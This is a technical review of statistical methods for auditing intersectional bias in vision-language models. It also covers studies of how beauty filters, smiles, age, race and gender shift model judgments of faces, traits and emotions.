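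The same data would allow a more direct test. For each face, one could subtract the original score from the filtered score, then average the changes separately for women and men and report the difference between the two averages in points. To calculate the uncertainty, one would resample people at random, keeping each person's scores together. The interval would show how much the result depends on these 462 people. Adding more scenarios could not make up for having too few faces.

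### Why the largest gap grows with the number of subgroups

Studies with many subgroups often report only the most extreme result. For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard and colleagues used a measure called MaxSkew. They entered a neutral phrase such as "a construction worker" and had a model retrieve the best-matching pictures. For each subgroup they calculated

Skew = ln(actual share of the retrieved pictures / desired share)

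and MaxSkew is the highest value for any subgroup. The number of retrieved pictures equals the number of subgroups, so a perfectly even result contains one picture of each. If one of 12 subgroups takes three of the 12 places, MaxSkew is at least ln 3, or 1.10.

An unbiased system could easily produce that value. If every place went to a random subgroup, the chance that at least one subgroup would get three or more places would be 60% in the part of the dataset that combines physical characteristics with gender (10 subgroups), 69% in the part that combines race with gender (12 subgroups) and 96% in the part that combines physical characteristics with race (30 subgroups).

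Random draws are probably too harsh a standard, though. Howard and colleagues found several occupations for which CLIP had a MaxSkew of zero, which would almost never happen if each place were random. The pictures in a set share the same scene, so a whole set may rank near the top together and fill the places evenly. Chance also doesn't explain why race with gender had the most skew of the three parts, since it has far fewer subgroups than physical characteristics with race. A better baseline would be to shuffle the subgroup labels within each set many times and calculate MaxSkew each time.

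Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, applied a similar idea to written answers. Software scores each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, or how likely it is to be offensive. MaxToxicity is the highest score among the texts for a set of matched pictures minus the lowest. They argue that high toxicity towards a single subgroup could be lost in an average, which is a good reason to look at extremes. They also acknowledge that the measure does not show how many subgroups differ, or whether the same one always gets the highest score.

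But chatbots can answer differently each time they see the same picture, so MaxToxicity will be above zero even for a model that treats everyone alike. If toxicity scores vary at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, the gap between the highest and lowest will average 0.03 with two pictures, 0.10 with 12 and 0.12 with 30. Howard and colleagues calculated MaxToxicity separately for each of three random seeds. Averaging the three scores for each picture first would have reduced this noise by a factor of about 1.7. Researchers can also record which subgroup scores highest in each set. By chance, each of 12 subgroups would score highest in about one set in twelve, so if one does so much more often, the model is probably treating it differently.

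Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this is a general problem. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups and tested six measures of disparity, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups. All six exaggerated the true disparity, and did so more as the number of groups grew. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% for every group, the best and worst groups would differ by roughly 28 percentage points by chance alone. Differential fairness has the same weakness because it depends on the largest ratio between two subgroups.

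Their solution is to measure the variance between groups and subtract the part that sampling error would produce:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Researchers usually put an interval around such a figure with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the people already in the data, but this adds sampling noise a second time. In simulations where all groups had equal accuracy, the supposed 95% intervals never contained the true variance in 1,000 attempts, with or without the correction. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the extra noise as well, and their intervals then contained the true variance at least 93% of the time in all four of their scenarios. When they applied this method to a model that predicts income, an apparently clear disparity across race and age in how often the model recognised high earners was no longer statistically significant.

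### Small subgroups

Even after correcting the overall variance, an auditor does not know how one small subgroup fares. Herlihy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a sample of 5,000 hospital patients that includes 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race have fewer than 25 patients.

Shrinkage reduces the noise by moving each subgroup's observed rate towards the overall rate. In one common version,

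estimate = overall rate + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (observed rate − overall rate)

where n is the size of the subgroup, σ² is the variance between individuals and τ² is the true variance between subgroups. Suppose the overall adverse rate is 20% and true subgroup rates typically differ from it by 5 points. If 5 people in a subgroup of 10 get the adverse answer, the observed rate is 50% but the estimate is only 24%. With 200 out of 400, the observed rate is the same but the estimate is 46%.

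Herlihy and colleagues developed a more informative version, structured regression. It describes each subgroup's rate with general terms for gender, age and race, plus a separate term for the subgroup itself. It can also include other information, such as how often patients had visited the hospital. The method then chooses coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (predicted rate − observed rate)² / (squared standard error) + λ × Σ |θ|

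The first sum runs over subgroups and rewards a close fit, with more weight on large subgroups. The second penalises large coefficients. If λ is 0, the estimates equal the observed rates, and if λ is very large, every subgroup gets the same rate. The researchers choose λ by testing which value best predicts data left out of the fit. An estimate for older Hispanic women can therefore draw on the results for women, older people and Hispanic people, even if hardly any patients belong to all three groups.

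In 20 simulated audits of hospital data, this method was much more accurate than using the observed rates, particularly for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Simpler kinds of shrinkage did almost as well. Shrinkage improves average accuracy across subgroups, but it can be wrong about an exceptional one. If the true rate in the subgroup of 10 were 50%, an estimate of 24% would hide most of the harm, so auditors should also publish the raw counts.

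Epidemiologists use a related method with the unwieldy name of multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. It places each person in a stratum, meaning a combination of attributes, and gives every stratum a random effect. A first model contains only these random effects and estimates what share of all the variation between individuals lies between strata:

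share = variance between strata / (variance between strata + variance within strata)

A second model adds separate effects for each attribute. Any variation between strata that remains reflects interactions.

In the earlier table, where Black men and white women had adverse rates of 30% and the other two subgroups 10%, the variance between strata is 0.10² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Strata therefore account for only about 6% of the total variance, even though some subgroups have three times the adverse rate of others. Separate effects of gender and race would explain none of the variation between subgroups, so all of it comes from the interaction. In a real study, *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, strata accounted for 23.2% of the differences in who had a primary care provider. Age explained 48.4% of the variation between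 strata, and gender 5%.

According to *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, which divided people into 180 strata, MAIHDA produces fewer false alarms about small groups than conventional regression because it shrinks their interaction effects. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, Humbert (2024) used a survey of over 42,000 people and found that the share of variance between strata was not significantly related to the number of strata. This is an advantage over measures based on the largest gap.

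*Understanding unequal ageing* describes a dispute over how to interpret the results. Lizotte and colleagues questioned what the models show about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues replied that the concerns were unfounded. A face dataset with two genders and six racial categories also has only 12 strata, which is few for estimating how much outcomes vary between strata. The basic model compares only the average outcomes of strata, so to study a cue, researchers would also have to let its effect differ between them.

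### Searching for subgroups automatically

All these methods require someone to choose the subgroups first. The auditor proposed by Kearns and colleagues instead searches a large family of subgroups, using a property of their size-weighted measure. Each person gets a score of 1 for an adverse answer and 0 otherwise, minus the overall adverse rate. The sum of these scores over a subgroup, divided by the total number of people, equals the subgroup's share of the population times the difference between its adverse rate and the overall rate.

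In the earlier example with 50 Black women, the overall rate of adverse answers was 7.1%, so each adverse answer counts as 0.929 and each favourable answer as −0.071. The 50 women have an expected 12.5 adverse answers and 37.5 favourable ones, whose values add up to about 8.95. Dividing by 1,000 people gives 0.00895, as before. The worst-treated subgroup is the one with the highest total. To look for it, one can fit a regression that predicts these values from gender, race and age, and examine the people for whom the prediction is positive.

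This approach also works for appearance cues. With pictures of each person with and without the cue, a researcher can use the change in that person's score instead of the adverse answers, and look for a rule that predicts unusually large or small changes. That could reveal, for example, that smiling helps everyone except older Black women, even if nobody had thought to test that group separately.

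Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses such a search to find errors and then corrects them. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that 70% of the people it rates 70% likely to be over 25 really are. Multicalibration requires this within every subgroup in a large family. An algorithm looks for a subgroup and a probability level where the predictions are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and searches again. If the affected people make up 5% of the population and the predictions are off by 10 points, the correction lowers the mean squared error by 0.05 × 0.10² = 0.0005. That error cannot fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop. The algorithm needs correct answers to check the predictions against, so it could help with age checks but not with judgments of who looks "confident", because there is no record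 of who truly is.

Any automatic search will also find subgroups that only appear to be badly treated. With 168 subgroups and a 5% threshold, about eight would seem significant by chance. The simplest safeguard is to search for subgroups in half of the faces, then test them on the other half. This leaves fewer faces for each step, which is a serious problem because detecting interactions already requires so many.

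| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cue have a larger effect in one group? | Difference of differences, or a regression with an interaction term | May need 4 to 16 times as many faces as the main effect |
| Do the same faces or prompts appear repeatedly? | Changes within each face, or a mixed-effects model | More questions cannot replace more faces |
| Does the pattern hold across many scenarios? | Average change per face, with people resampled as a whole | Similar scenarios are not separate evidence |
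| How much do many subgroups differ overall? | Corrected variance, or the largest gap compared with shuffled labels | Uncorrected gaps grow by chance |
| What is the rate in a very small subgroup? | Shrinkage or structured regression | Can hide an exceptional subgroup |
| How much variation remains after separate effects? | MAIHDA | Imprecise with few subgroups |
| Which subgroup has everyone overlooked? | Automated search | Needs confirmation on new faces |

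## Does attractiveness sway models more for some groups than for others?

In the largest test so far, a beauty filter changed vision-language models' answers more for women than for men and more for middle-aged people than for older ones. It had less effect for Asian and Black people. The filter also improved some groups' looks more than others', which may explain part of this pattern. In a field experiment with real employers, by contrast, good looks helped only men.

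### The halo effect in people

*What Is Beautiful Is Good* (1972), by Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster, is a classic study of the halo effect of good looks. Its participants expected attractive people to be more intelligent and more successful in life. As Gulati and colleagues recount in their 2024 study of human raters, Dion's team found no sign that the effect depended on the gender of the rater or the person rated. Some later studies did find that gender mattered, but most were small and used few faces, and several only had men rate women or women rate men.

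In the much larger 2024 study, 2,748 participants scored the original and filtered portraits of 462 people, described earlier, from 1 to 7 for attractiveness and four other traits. The filter raised the average attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01, and ratings of all four other traits rose with it. The last column below is derived from the regression lines that Gulati and colleagues published.

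| Trait | Gain per point of attractiveness, original portraits | Gain per point, filtered portraits | Average gain from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | about 0.5 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | about 0.3 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | about 0.7 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | about 0.8 |

An extra point of attractiveness raised perceived intelligence less than half as much among the filtered portraits as among the unfiltered ones. Gulati and colleagues think the effect saturates, so that once a face is attractive enough, making it more attractive hardly makes the person seem more intelligent. For the same reason, a test of AI models that starts with very attractive faces may find only a weak halo effect.

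Raters of both genders found women more attractive than men but less intelligent, and both gaps were wider in the filtered portraits. They also found women more trustworthy in the original portraits, but male raters found men and women about equally trustworthy in the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues rescaled the ratings of original and filtered portraits separately and warn against comparing the two scales directly. Their data therefore support a wider gap in perceived intelligence between women and men after filtering, but not their claim that men see women as less intelligent once they are filtered.

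Gulati and colleagues' main regressions give attractiveness the same weight for men's and women's faces, so they can't show whether attractiveness matters more in judgments of women. Their paper cites a hiring experiment by Kunst and colleagues that did test this, in which gender and attractiveness interacted only when men rated the competence of female applicants.

Raters found people aged 19 to 31 more attractive than the middle-aged (39 to 55) and the old (over 69), and younger faces also seemed more sociable. Older faces seemed more intelligent and trustworthy, particularly after filtering. Ethnicity made no significant difference to attractiveness ratings with or without the filter, and the halo effect appeared for every ethnic group, even when the rater was from a different group. But 83% of the raters were white and most lived in Britain or the United States, so the study provides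 little evidence about how other populations judge these faces.

### Seven models and 91 questions

In 2025, Gulati and colleagues gave the same 924 pictures to seven openly available vision-language models: Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek, Molmo, Qwen2, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5. The models are small, with 4 billion to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Each model answered 91 forced-choice questions about every picture 12 times, for a total of about 7 million prompts.

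| Kind of question | Example | Questions | Average share affected by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a gender stereotype | Doctor or nurse | 19 | 73.7% |
| Jobs with a racial stereotype | Bus driver or manicurist | 12 | 79.8% |
| Jobs where looks may help | Model or makeup artist | 8 | 91.1% |
| Good and bad traits | Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 33 | 92.6% |
| Other traits and hobbies | Geek or jock | 8 | 71.4% |
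| Living conditions and status | Home owner or renter | 11 | 83.1% |
| All questions | | 91 | 83.8% |

The share of affected questions ranged from 79.1% for Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek. The published paper gives a higher overall average in its abstract, and it gives both 94.8% and 92.6% for the good and bad traits. The lower figures are safer to use because they match the averages of the seven models' results in the published table.

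For the good and bad traits, every significant change favoured the filtered picture except on three questions for DeepSeek and one for Qwen2. Gulati and colleagues define the halo effect as a significant change in the flattering direction, so these four results shouldn't count towards it. Without them, the models showed a halo effect on about 91% of the questions.

The nine-in-ten figure overstates how often looks affect a model's judgments of character, because the researchers picked traits that were likely to show the effect. They favoured words close in meaning to terms such as "beautiful" and "ugly", along with their opposites. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but the jobs with a gender stereotype are a fairer test of how common it is, since the researchers chose them for a different reason. The filter still affected almost three quarters of those questions,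 though a significant effect can be anything from 1 to 47 percentage points (see the previous section).

Gender, age and race also affected many answers when the researchers ignored attractiveness. On average across the models, answers differed significantly by gender on 76.5% of the questions, by age on 69.2% and by race on 62.3%. Gender changed the answers on 93.2% of the questions about gender-stereotyped jobs, and each time the models linked men more strongly with the stereotypically male job. Race changed the answers on only 35.7% of the questions about racially stereotyped jobs, but 93.3% of those differences matched the stereotype. The models were most likely to describe Indian people as "immigrant" or "foreign", and least likely to describe white people that way.

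Gulati and colleagues conclude that attractiveness matters about as much as gender, race and age. Their percentages are weak support for this, because the tests used different numbers of pictures: 924 for attractiveness and gender, 600 for race and 324 for age. With fewer pictures, an effect of the same size is less likely to be significant. Comparing effect sizes in percentage points would be more informative.

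### An uneven filter

The filter affected answers about women more than answers about men in all seven models. This result was clearest for Pixtral and least clear for Phi 3.5. The rank sums from the Wilcoxon tests imply that the effect was stronger for men on at most about 9 of the 91 questions for Pixtral and about 20 for Phi 3.5.

The consistency is impressive, but it could come from the filter's uneven strength, which was 1.53 points of attractiveness for women and 1.34 for men. For small effects, the H statistic that Gulati and colleagues used grows roughly with the square of the change, so even if each point of attractiveness mattered equally for both genders, H would tend to be larger for women by a factor of

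(1.53 / 1.34)² ≈ 1.30

This assumes that the answers are equally spread out for women and men. The filter may also have improved women's pictures more than men's, and testing more models on the same pictures cannot rule that out. The researchers already have human ratings for every picture, so they could check by comparing women and men whose pictures improved by the same amount. Until then, the result is good evidence that this filter has a larger effect on the models' answers for women, and weaker evidence that attractiveness itself sways the models more for women.

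The findings on age fit this explanation less well. The effect tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for older people, which fits their average gains of 1.57 and 1.38 points. But young people gained only 1.18 points, so if only the size of the improvement mattered, the largest gap should be between the middle-aged and the young. Gulati and colleagues found no significant difference between those two groups. The models may respond more strongly to each point of attractiveness in a young face. With only 54 people in each age group, the test could also have missed a real difference.

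Apparent age is another possible cause, since the filter took more years off middle-aged people than off older ones.

The effect was weaker for Asian and Black people and did not differ significantly between these two groups. Unequal improvement from filtering seems a less likely explanation here than for gender, because human raters found no significant differences in attractiveness between ethnic groups before or after filtering. The racial pattern is therefore potentially more interesting than the gender pattern, but it was less consistent across models, and each group contained only 50 people.

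The weaker effect for Asian and Black people could mean that the models judge them less by their looks. It could also mean that the models give them less credit for looking good than they give others, or that the models already gave them the flattering answer so often that the filter could add little. H cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the weaker effect is not necessarily good news for either group.

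### How the filter changed other biases

Gulati and colleagues also tested whether bias by gender, age or race was stronger in the filtered pictures or in the originals.

| Bias | Stronger in filtered pictures | Stronger in original pictures | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 models | None | 2 models |
| Age | None | 1 model | 6 models |
| Race | None | 3 models | 4 models |

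Gender bias grew in every model except Qwen2 and Pixtral. Race bias shrank in Phi 3.5, Molmo and Pixtral, and age bias shrank only in Pixtral. Most comparisons for age and race showed no significant change, so the evidence that filters reduce these biases comes from a minority of models.

Pixtral showed one of the clearest differences between women and men in the filter's effect, yet no significant growth in gender bias. This can happen because the change in the gender gap also depends on where each group starts. Suppose a filter raises the share of "confident" answers by 20 percentage points for women and 10 for men, an interaction of 10 points. If both start at 50%, women end up at 70% and men at 60%, which creates a 10-point gender gap. If women start at 40% and men at 50%, both end up at 60% and the gap disappears.

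The same reasoning applies to race. A filter that helps Black people less than white people can narrow the gap between them if Black people started ahead, or widen it if they started behind. The average answers for each group before and after filtering would show which happened on each question.

Gulati and colleagues suggest that race bias fell because filters make faces from different groups look more alike. This may be true for models, but human raters did not find the groups harder to tell apart after filtering. Their explanation for age is more convincing, because a filter that takes more years off middle-aged and older people than off the young brings the groups' apparent ages closer together.

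Each of these tests combines attractiveness with only one protected attribute. The researchers could not test race and age together because the pictures that vary in age show only white people. They could have compared Black women with Black men, but they report results only by race or by gender, which could hide opposite effects in these two groups.

The results may also not extend beyond the experiment, because the researchers allowed no neutral answer, left out commercial models such as GPT-4, and did not try other wordings of their questions.

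### Newer models

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, came fairly close to repeating the experiment on newer models. They tested six open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, with 25 forced choices similar to those in the earlier study. They generated 500 faces and edited one feature at a time, such as acne, glasses, lipstick or clothing, instead of using a filter that changes many things at once. They measured how much each edit changed the share of flattering answers about the same face, which shows the size and direction of an effect much more clearly than H does.

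Averaged over all the edits, the share of "stylish" answers rose by about 24 percentage points and the share of "wealthy" answers by 11. The average changes for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" were close to zero. Appearance evidently affected the models' judgments of taste and wealth but had very little effect on their judgments of morals.

This null result limits how far one can generalise from the strong halo effect in the earlier study, but does not refute that finding. A new jacket or a pair of glasses may have little effect on how honest a model judges someone to be, even if reshaping the face does have an effect. The earlier study also edited photographs, whereas this one edited AI-generated faces, which people tend to find more attractive. If the halo effect levels off at high attractiveness in models, as it seems to in people, edits to generated faces would have less effect. Finally,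 the earlier study counted significant changes, many of which could be too small to stand out in an average.

Kolli and colleagues found that the effects of several cues depended on the group. Acne lowered the share of flattering answers by 6.5 points for young faces, 5.4 for middle-aged ones and 3.8 for elderly ones. Multiple piercings lowered it by 2.3 points for men but raised it by 1.1 for women. Long hair lowered it by 2.1 points for men and raised it by 0.6 for women. These interactions, measured on the same faces, are real but small, at roughly 3 points each.

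The interaction between clothing and age is larger but harder to interpret. Smart casual clothes raised the share of flattering answers by 17.3 points for elderly people and 8.2 for young people, and Kolli and colleagues conclude that age amplifies the effect of fashion. But the original pictures showed only the head and shoulders, while the clothing pictures showed the whole body. Elderly people gained between 6.5 and 9.1 points more than young people in all eight styles reported by age, even in streetwear, which lowered the share for young people. Because the difference is so similar across styles, it suggests that the wider picture itself helped elderly people, perhaps because wrinkles are less visible when the face is smaller. Full-body pictures in plain clothes would be a better baseline.

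Gemma 4 shows some signs of improvement over Gemma 3. An edit changed the share of flattering answers by at least 25 percentage points in 30% of cases with Gemma 3, but in only 13% with Gemma 4. The average effect fell by 42% for judgments about wealth and style, and by up to 58% for personality judgments. However, this compares only two models, which also differ in size. Qwen3-VL had the smallest average shift, and its answers did not change in 80% of cases. It may ignore appearance, but its answers would also stay the same if it rated everyone competent.

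There is less evidence on commercial models. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated for attractiveness. The models ranked the faces in much the same order as people did, but gave higher scores in a narrower range. Gender and ethnicity had no consistent relationship with the scores across models. All the researchers work for a company that sells personalised beauty advice, although they registered their analysis plan before collecting the models' ratings.

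This shows that commercial models can recognise what people find attractive, which a halo effect requires, but not that they credit attractive people with other virtues. Grandas and colleagues point to experiments by Kramer in 2025 that found a halo effect in ChatGPT. Some of those experiments made the model choose between faces from opposite ends of a scale, which makes an effect easier to detect but is weak evidence about the ordinary faces in between. When Kramer asked for ratings of individual faces, ChatGPT was less consistent from one attempt to the next than people were.

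Attractiveness can affect a model's error rate as well as its judgments. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) generated 13,200 faces and found that gender classifiers made more mistakes on the less attractive ones, especially those of non-white women. An audit that uses only flattering pictures could therefore underestimate the error rates that earlier audits found for darker-skinned women.

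### Photographs on job applications

In hiring, an attractive photograph may help men more than women. *Are Good-Looking People More Employable?* describes an experiment that sent 5,312 CVs in pairs to 2,656 advertised jobs. The CVs in each pair were nearly identical, but one had no photograph and the other had a picture of an attractive or plain-looking man or woman. Attractive men received almost twice as many callbacks as plain-looking men. Attractive women had no such advantage over plain-looking women, and women without a photograph did better than both.

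This is a true interaction between attractiveness and gender, but in the opposite direction to the one in the seven models. The tasks also differ, since a model describes a woman in a filtered picture, for example as "confident", while an employer decides whether to call her back. An employer may have a more favourable impression of an attractive woman and still not call her back, so it is risky to predict how an AI recruiter would treat attractive women from the adjectives a model assigns to them.

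The type of job probably matters too. Ma (2025) used human ratings to predict how suitable faces would seem for several jobs. Suitability for retail sales was strongly associated with attractiveness. For back-office jobs and financial advice, looking competent mattered more, and appearance-based traits such as attractiveness had weaker or negative associations. Customer contact alone does not explain the difference, because financial advisers also deal with clients.

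In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job in a simulated hiring experiment. Some participants saw ordinary photographs, some saw retouched versions of the same faces, and others saw AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. The applicants' written qualifications were the same in all three groups.

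| Photograph | Share of applicants advanced to interview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% |
| Retouched | 82.7% |
| Attractive AI-generated | 84.8% |

Neither difference from the ordinary photographs was statistically significant. The generated faces did slightly better on ratings, by 0.16 points for hireability and 0.13 for trustworthiness, while retouching made no significant difference to either. The null result for retouching is not very surprising, because the researchers smoothed and brightened the skin without changing the shape of the face, a much milder edit than the filter in the studies by Gulati and colleagues.

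The generated faces had only a small effect. Earlier raters had scored them 2.76 points higher for attractiveness than the ordinary faces, so each point of attractiveness corresponded to only about 0.05 points of trustworthiness. In the 2024 study, where raters saw only a face, each point corresponded to about 0.2. The comparison is rough, since the generated faces also differed in polish and demographic make-up, and some participants may have distrusted faces that looked artificial. But it suggests that a photograph matters less when people also see someone's qualifications. The same may be true of AI models, in which case tests that show them only a face would overstate the effect of looks in real recruitment.

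Other applicants also fared worse when they appeared alongside the attractive generated faces. All the participants assessed the same 12 real people, mixed in among other profiles. Participants advanced these 12 to interview 77.4% of the time when the other profiles had ordinary photographs, and 72.5% when they had generated faces. Alvero and colleagues cannot say whether attractiveness caused the difference, but it fits older experiments in which people seemed less attractive after raters had seen very good-looking faces. Most audits give a model one picture at a time, so they would miss this kind of effect.

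The closest evidence on AI recruiters concerns protected attributes. *PopResume* (2026) compared how vision-language models scored résumés with and without a generated photograph that matched the applicant's demographic group. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of demographics on the score, which is the part that does not act through qualifications or other features of the application. The experiment did not vary attractiveness, so it cannot show whether an AI recruiter would reward good looks only in men, as the employers did, or respond more to women's looks, as the seven models did when judging faces alone.

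## Do smiling and ageing change judgments differently by race and gender?

When Hausladen and colleagues varied the smile and the age of generated faces, CLIP's scores for Black women changed differently from those for other groups. Of six subgroups, Black women scored lowest on words for competence when frowning and highest when smiling broadly. The researchers tested only one version of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Several studies of newer models look at emotions instead, and the differences by race and gender vary from model to model.

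### Eight lists of words

The trait words came from two theories in social psychology. According to the stereotype content model, people judge strangers by warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can carry out their plans). The ABC model uses agency (status and power), beliefs (progressive or conservative) and communion (close to warmth). Warmth and competence have one word list each, and the three ABC dimensions have two opposing lists each, which makes eight. For example, "honest" is on the warmth list, "skilled" is on the competence list and "threatening" is on the negative communion list.

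Each word went into four phrasings, such as "a photo of a friendly person". A face's score on a list is an average over the words and phrasings:

score = average of [cos(face, phrase with the word) − cos(face, same phrase without the word)]

Subtracting the neutral score corrects for differences between individual faces as well as the group differences described in the first section. When a generated face matched the neutral phrase well, its counterparts of other races and genders tended to match it well too, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.66. The counterparts share features such as background and facial proportions, which have little to do with friendliness. The subtraction narrowed the spread of scores within each group.

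Some of the eight lists share words, so they are not independent tests. "Trustworthy", "sincere" and "friendly" appear under both warmth and positive communion, and "confident" appears under both competence and positive agency.

### Smiles compared with age and lighting

To find out which features mattered most, the researchers picked two pictures that differed in one feature and measured the gap between their scores, ignoring which was higher. They did this 1,000 times per list, which gave 8,000 differences for each feature. This produced the ranking mentioned earlier, in which smiling mattered more than age and lighting mattered about as much as age.

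The ranking depends partly on the pictures used. The expressions range from a frown to a broad grin, and age would probably have ranked first if the pictures had shown only faint smiles. The 8,000 differences also come from 100 starting faces, so the significance tests make the ranking look more certain than it is.

Lighting and smiling also affect scores differently. Uniform lighting raised a face's scores for both favourable and unfavourable words, and light from below lowered both. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that lighting affects how easily CLIP can link a face to any trait. Smiling raised the scores for words such as "powerful" and lowered those for words such as "powerless", and the scores for the two lists had a correlation of −0.99. For positive and negative communion, the correlation was weaker, at −0.54, and not statistically significant. The scores for progressive and conservative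 beliefs rose and fell together.

Individual identity affected judgments more than any of these features did. Two faces of the same race and gender typically differed more than two versions of one face that differed in race or gender. The group differences can still cause harm. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other only 58% of the time. But if an image search returns only faces above a cut-off that 5% of the lower-scoring group pass, it will return about 9% of the higher-scoring group.

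### The steepest curve

Black women's scores rose most steeply with smiling on four lists: competence, warmth, positive communion and conservative beliefs. On competence, they went from last place to first. An average over all expressions could hide this. Asian men had the highest scores on positive agency, conservative beliefs and negative communion.

Frowning Black women scored lowest on seven of the eight lists, including the one with "threatening", "unfriendly" and "dishonest", but not on the list with "powerless" and "meek". Their low scores therefore do not show that CLIP judged them harshly. On this evidence, CLIP did not link frowning Black women with hostility more than it did other frowning people.

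Smiling more lowered men's scores on the "threatening" list, as one would expect, but raised those of Asian and Black women. White women's scores fell and then rose as they smiled more. Hausladen and colleagues compare these results with an earlier study of human raters, in which gender affected judgments of honesty for unsmiling people but not for smiling ones. CLIP showed a gender difference on words such as "dishonest" but not on words such as "sincere".

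The neutral phrase may explain part of this. Suppose a smile raises every group's similarity to "a friendly person" by 0.01, but lowers the similarity to "a person" by 0.01 for Black women only. Their score for "friendly" then rises by 0.02 and everyone else's by 0.01, even though the friendly phrase itself responded equally to every group's smile. The same shift would also push up Black women's scores on unfavourable words. Comparing opposites directly would remove the problem, because the neutral phrase cancels out:

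(friendly − neutral) − (unfriendly − neutral) = friendly − unfriendly

The published curves show each list separately, so they do not rule out this possibility. It cannot be the full explanation, because on average smiling lowered the scores for "powerless" and similar words while it raised those for "powerful".

The smiles themselves could also differ between groups. *Reading Smiles* (2025) identifies visible teeth as a cue that few researchers have studied in vision-language models. If the image generator showed more teeth in one group's smiles, that alone might make the group's curve steeper. But the human checks of the edits, described earlier, make a large difference less likely.

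A more basic weakness is that the researchers describe the shapes of the curves but don't report a test of whether the slopes differ by more than chance. They could run this test on their data by calculating the difference of differences described earlier for each starting face.

### Warmth and competence with age

The age curves also set Black women apart:

| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
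| Black women | Highest when young, lowest in middle age, then rising | Falls steeply |
| White women | Lowest when young, highest in middle age, then falling | Falls less steeply |
| Men | Higher in old age | Roughly constant |

Black women's scores for positive agency and positive communion followed the same U shape as their warmth scores. Hausladen and colleagues suggest this might reflect the stereotype of the "strong Black woman", but they acknowledge that competence does not fit. They proposed the explanation after seeing the curves, so it needs a separate test.

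Some of these results differ from human judgments. In a 2022 study by Chatman and colleagues, raters saw white women as less warm in middle age than in youth, whereas CLIP's warmth scores between those ages rose for white women and fell for Black women. The raters saw no change in warmth as white men aged, but CLIP gave higher warmth scores to older men of all three races. Hausladen and colleagues warn against concluding that CLIP and people perceive age differently, because the human studies used fewer age categories and did not control for cues such as expression.

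For the job applicant in the earlier sections, an unsmiling Black woman in her sixties, the results for expression and age both suggest a low competence score. This experiment can't show whether the two disadvantages add up, because the generated faces vary in age at only one expression. As discussed earlier, the age patterns for Black women did not appear in ordinary photographs, so the findings on smiling are probably more reliable.

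### Would another model do the same?

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models and found human-like impressions of traits that a photograph cannot show, such as trustworthiness, only in the models trained on the largest dataset. "Trustworthy" is one of the six warmth words, so the warmth curves could look quite different in another CLIP model.

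*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured how likely five newer vision-language models were to answer "yes" when asked whether a person had a given trait. All five favoured people in their twenties, who got above-average "yes" probabilities on fewer than 26% of the negative traits. Four of the five gave women average or below-average probabilities on every negative trait. These results cover gender and age separately, so they cannot show whether the models treat older women worse than older men, as CLIP's competence scores might suggest.

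ChatGPT's ratings of dominance and trustworthiness tend to follow average human ratings, according to *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), an article about Kramer's experiments. This average agreement does not show whether ChatGPT shares CLIP's pattern.

### Guessing feelings from a neutral face

Models also attribute different feelings to people depending on their race and gender. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, gave four open models 2,100 short descriptions of emotional events, such as finding out that a friend had spread rumours. The models named the main emotion that a person would feel, given a label for that person (such as "a Black female"), a photograph, or both. The 400 photographs showed 50 women and 50 men from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white), all with neutral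 expressions.

With labels alone, the models answered "anger" 39% more often for Black people than for Asian people for the same events (about 34,300 times versus 24,600). They answered "shame" most often for Asian people. With photographs alone, the differences between races were smaller, but the models still answered "anger" most often for Black people.

When asked directly, the models correctly identified the race of the person in the photograph 77% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that the models recognise race but largely avoid basing their answers on it unless the text mentions it. Errors in identifying race may still explain some of the difference. If those errors were spread evenly over the other three groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as about 7.

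Gender had a more consistent effect. The models attributed more anger and frustration to men and more fear to women. With labels alone, they also attributed more sadness to women than to men, except among Black people. This interaction between race and gender disappeared with photographs, when the models attributed more sadness to women than to men of every race. The stereotype of the angry Black woman was one of the reasons for the study, but the study concluded that models attribute anger most readily to Black men.

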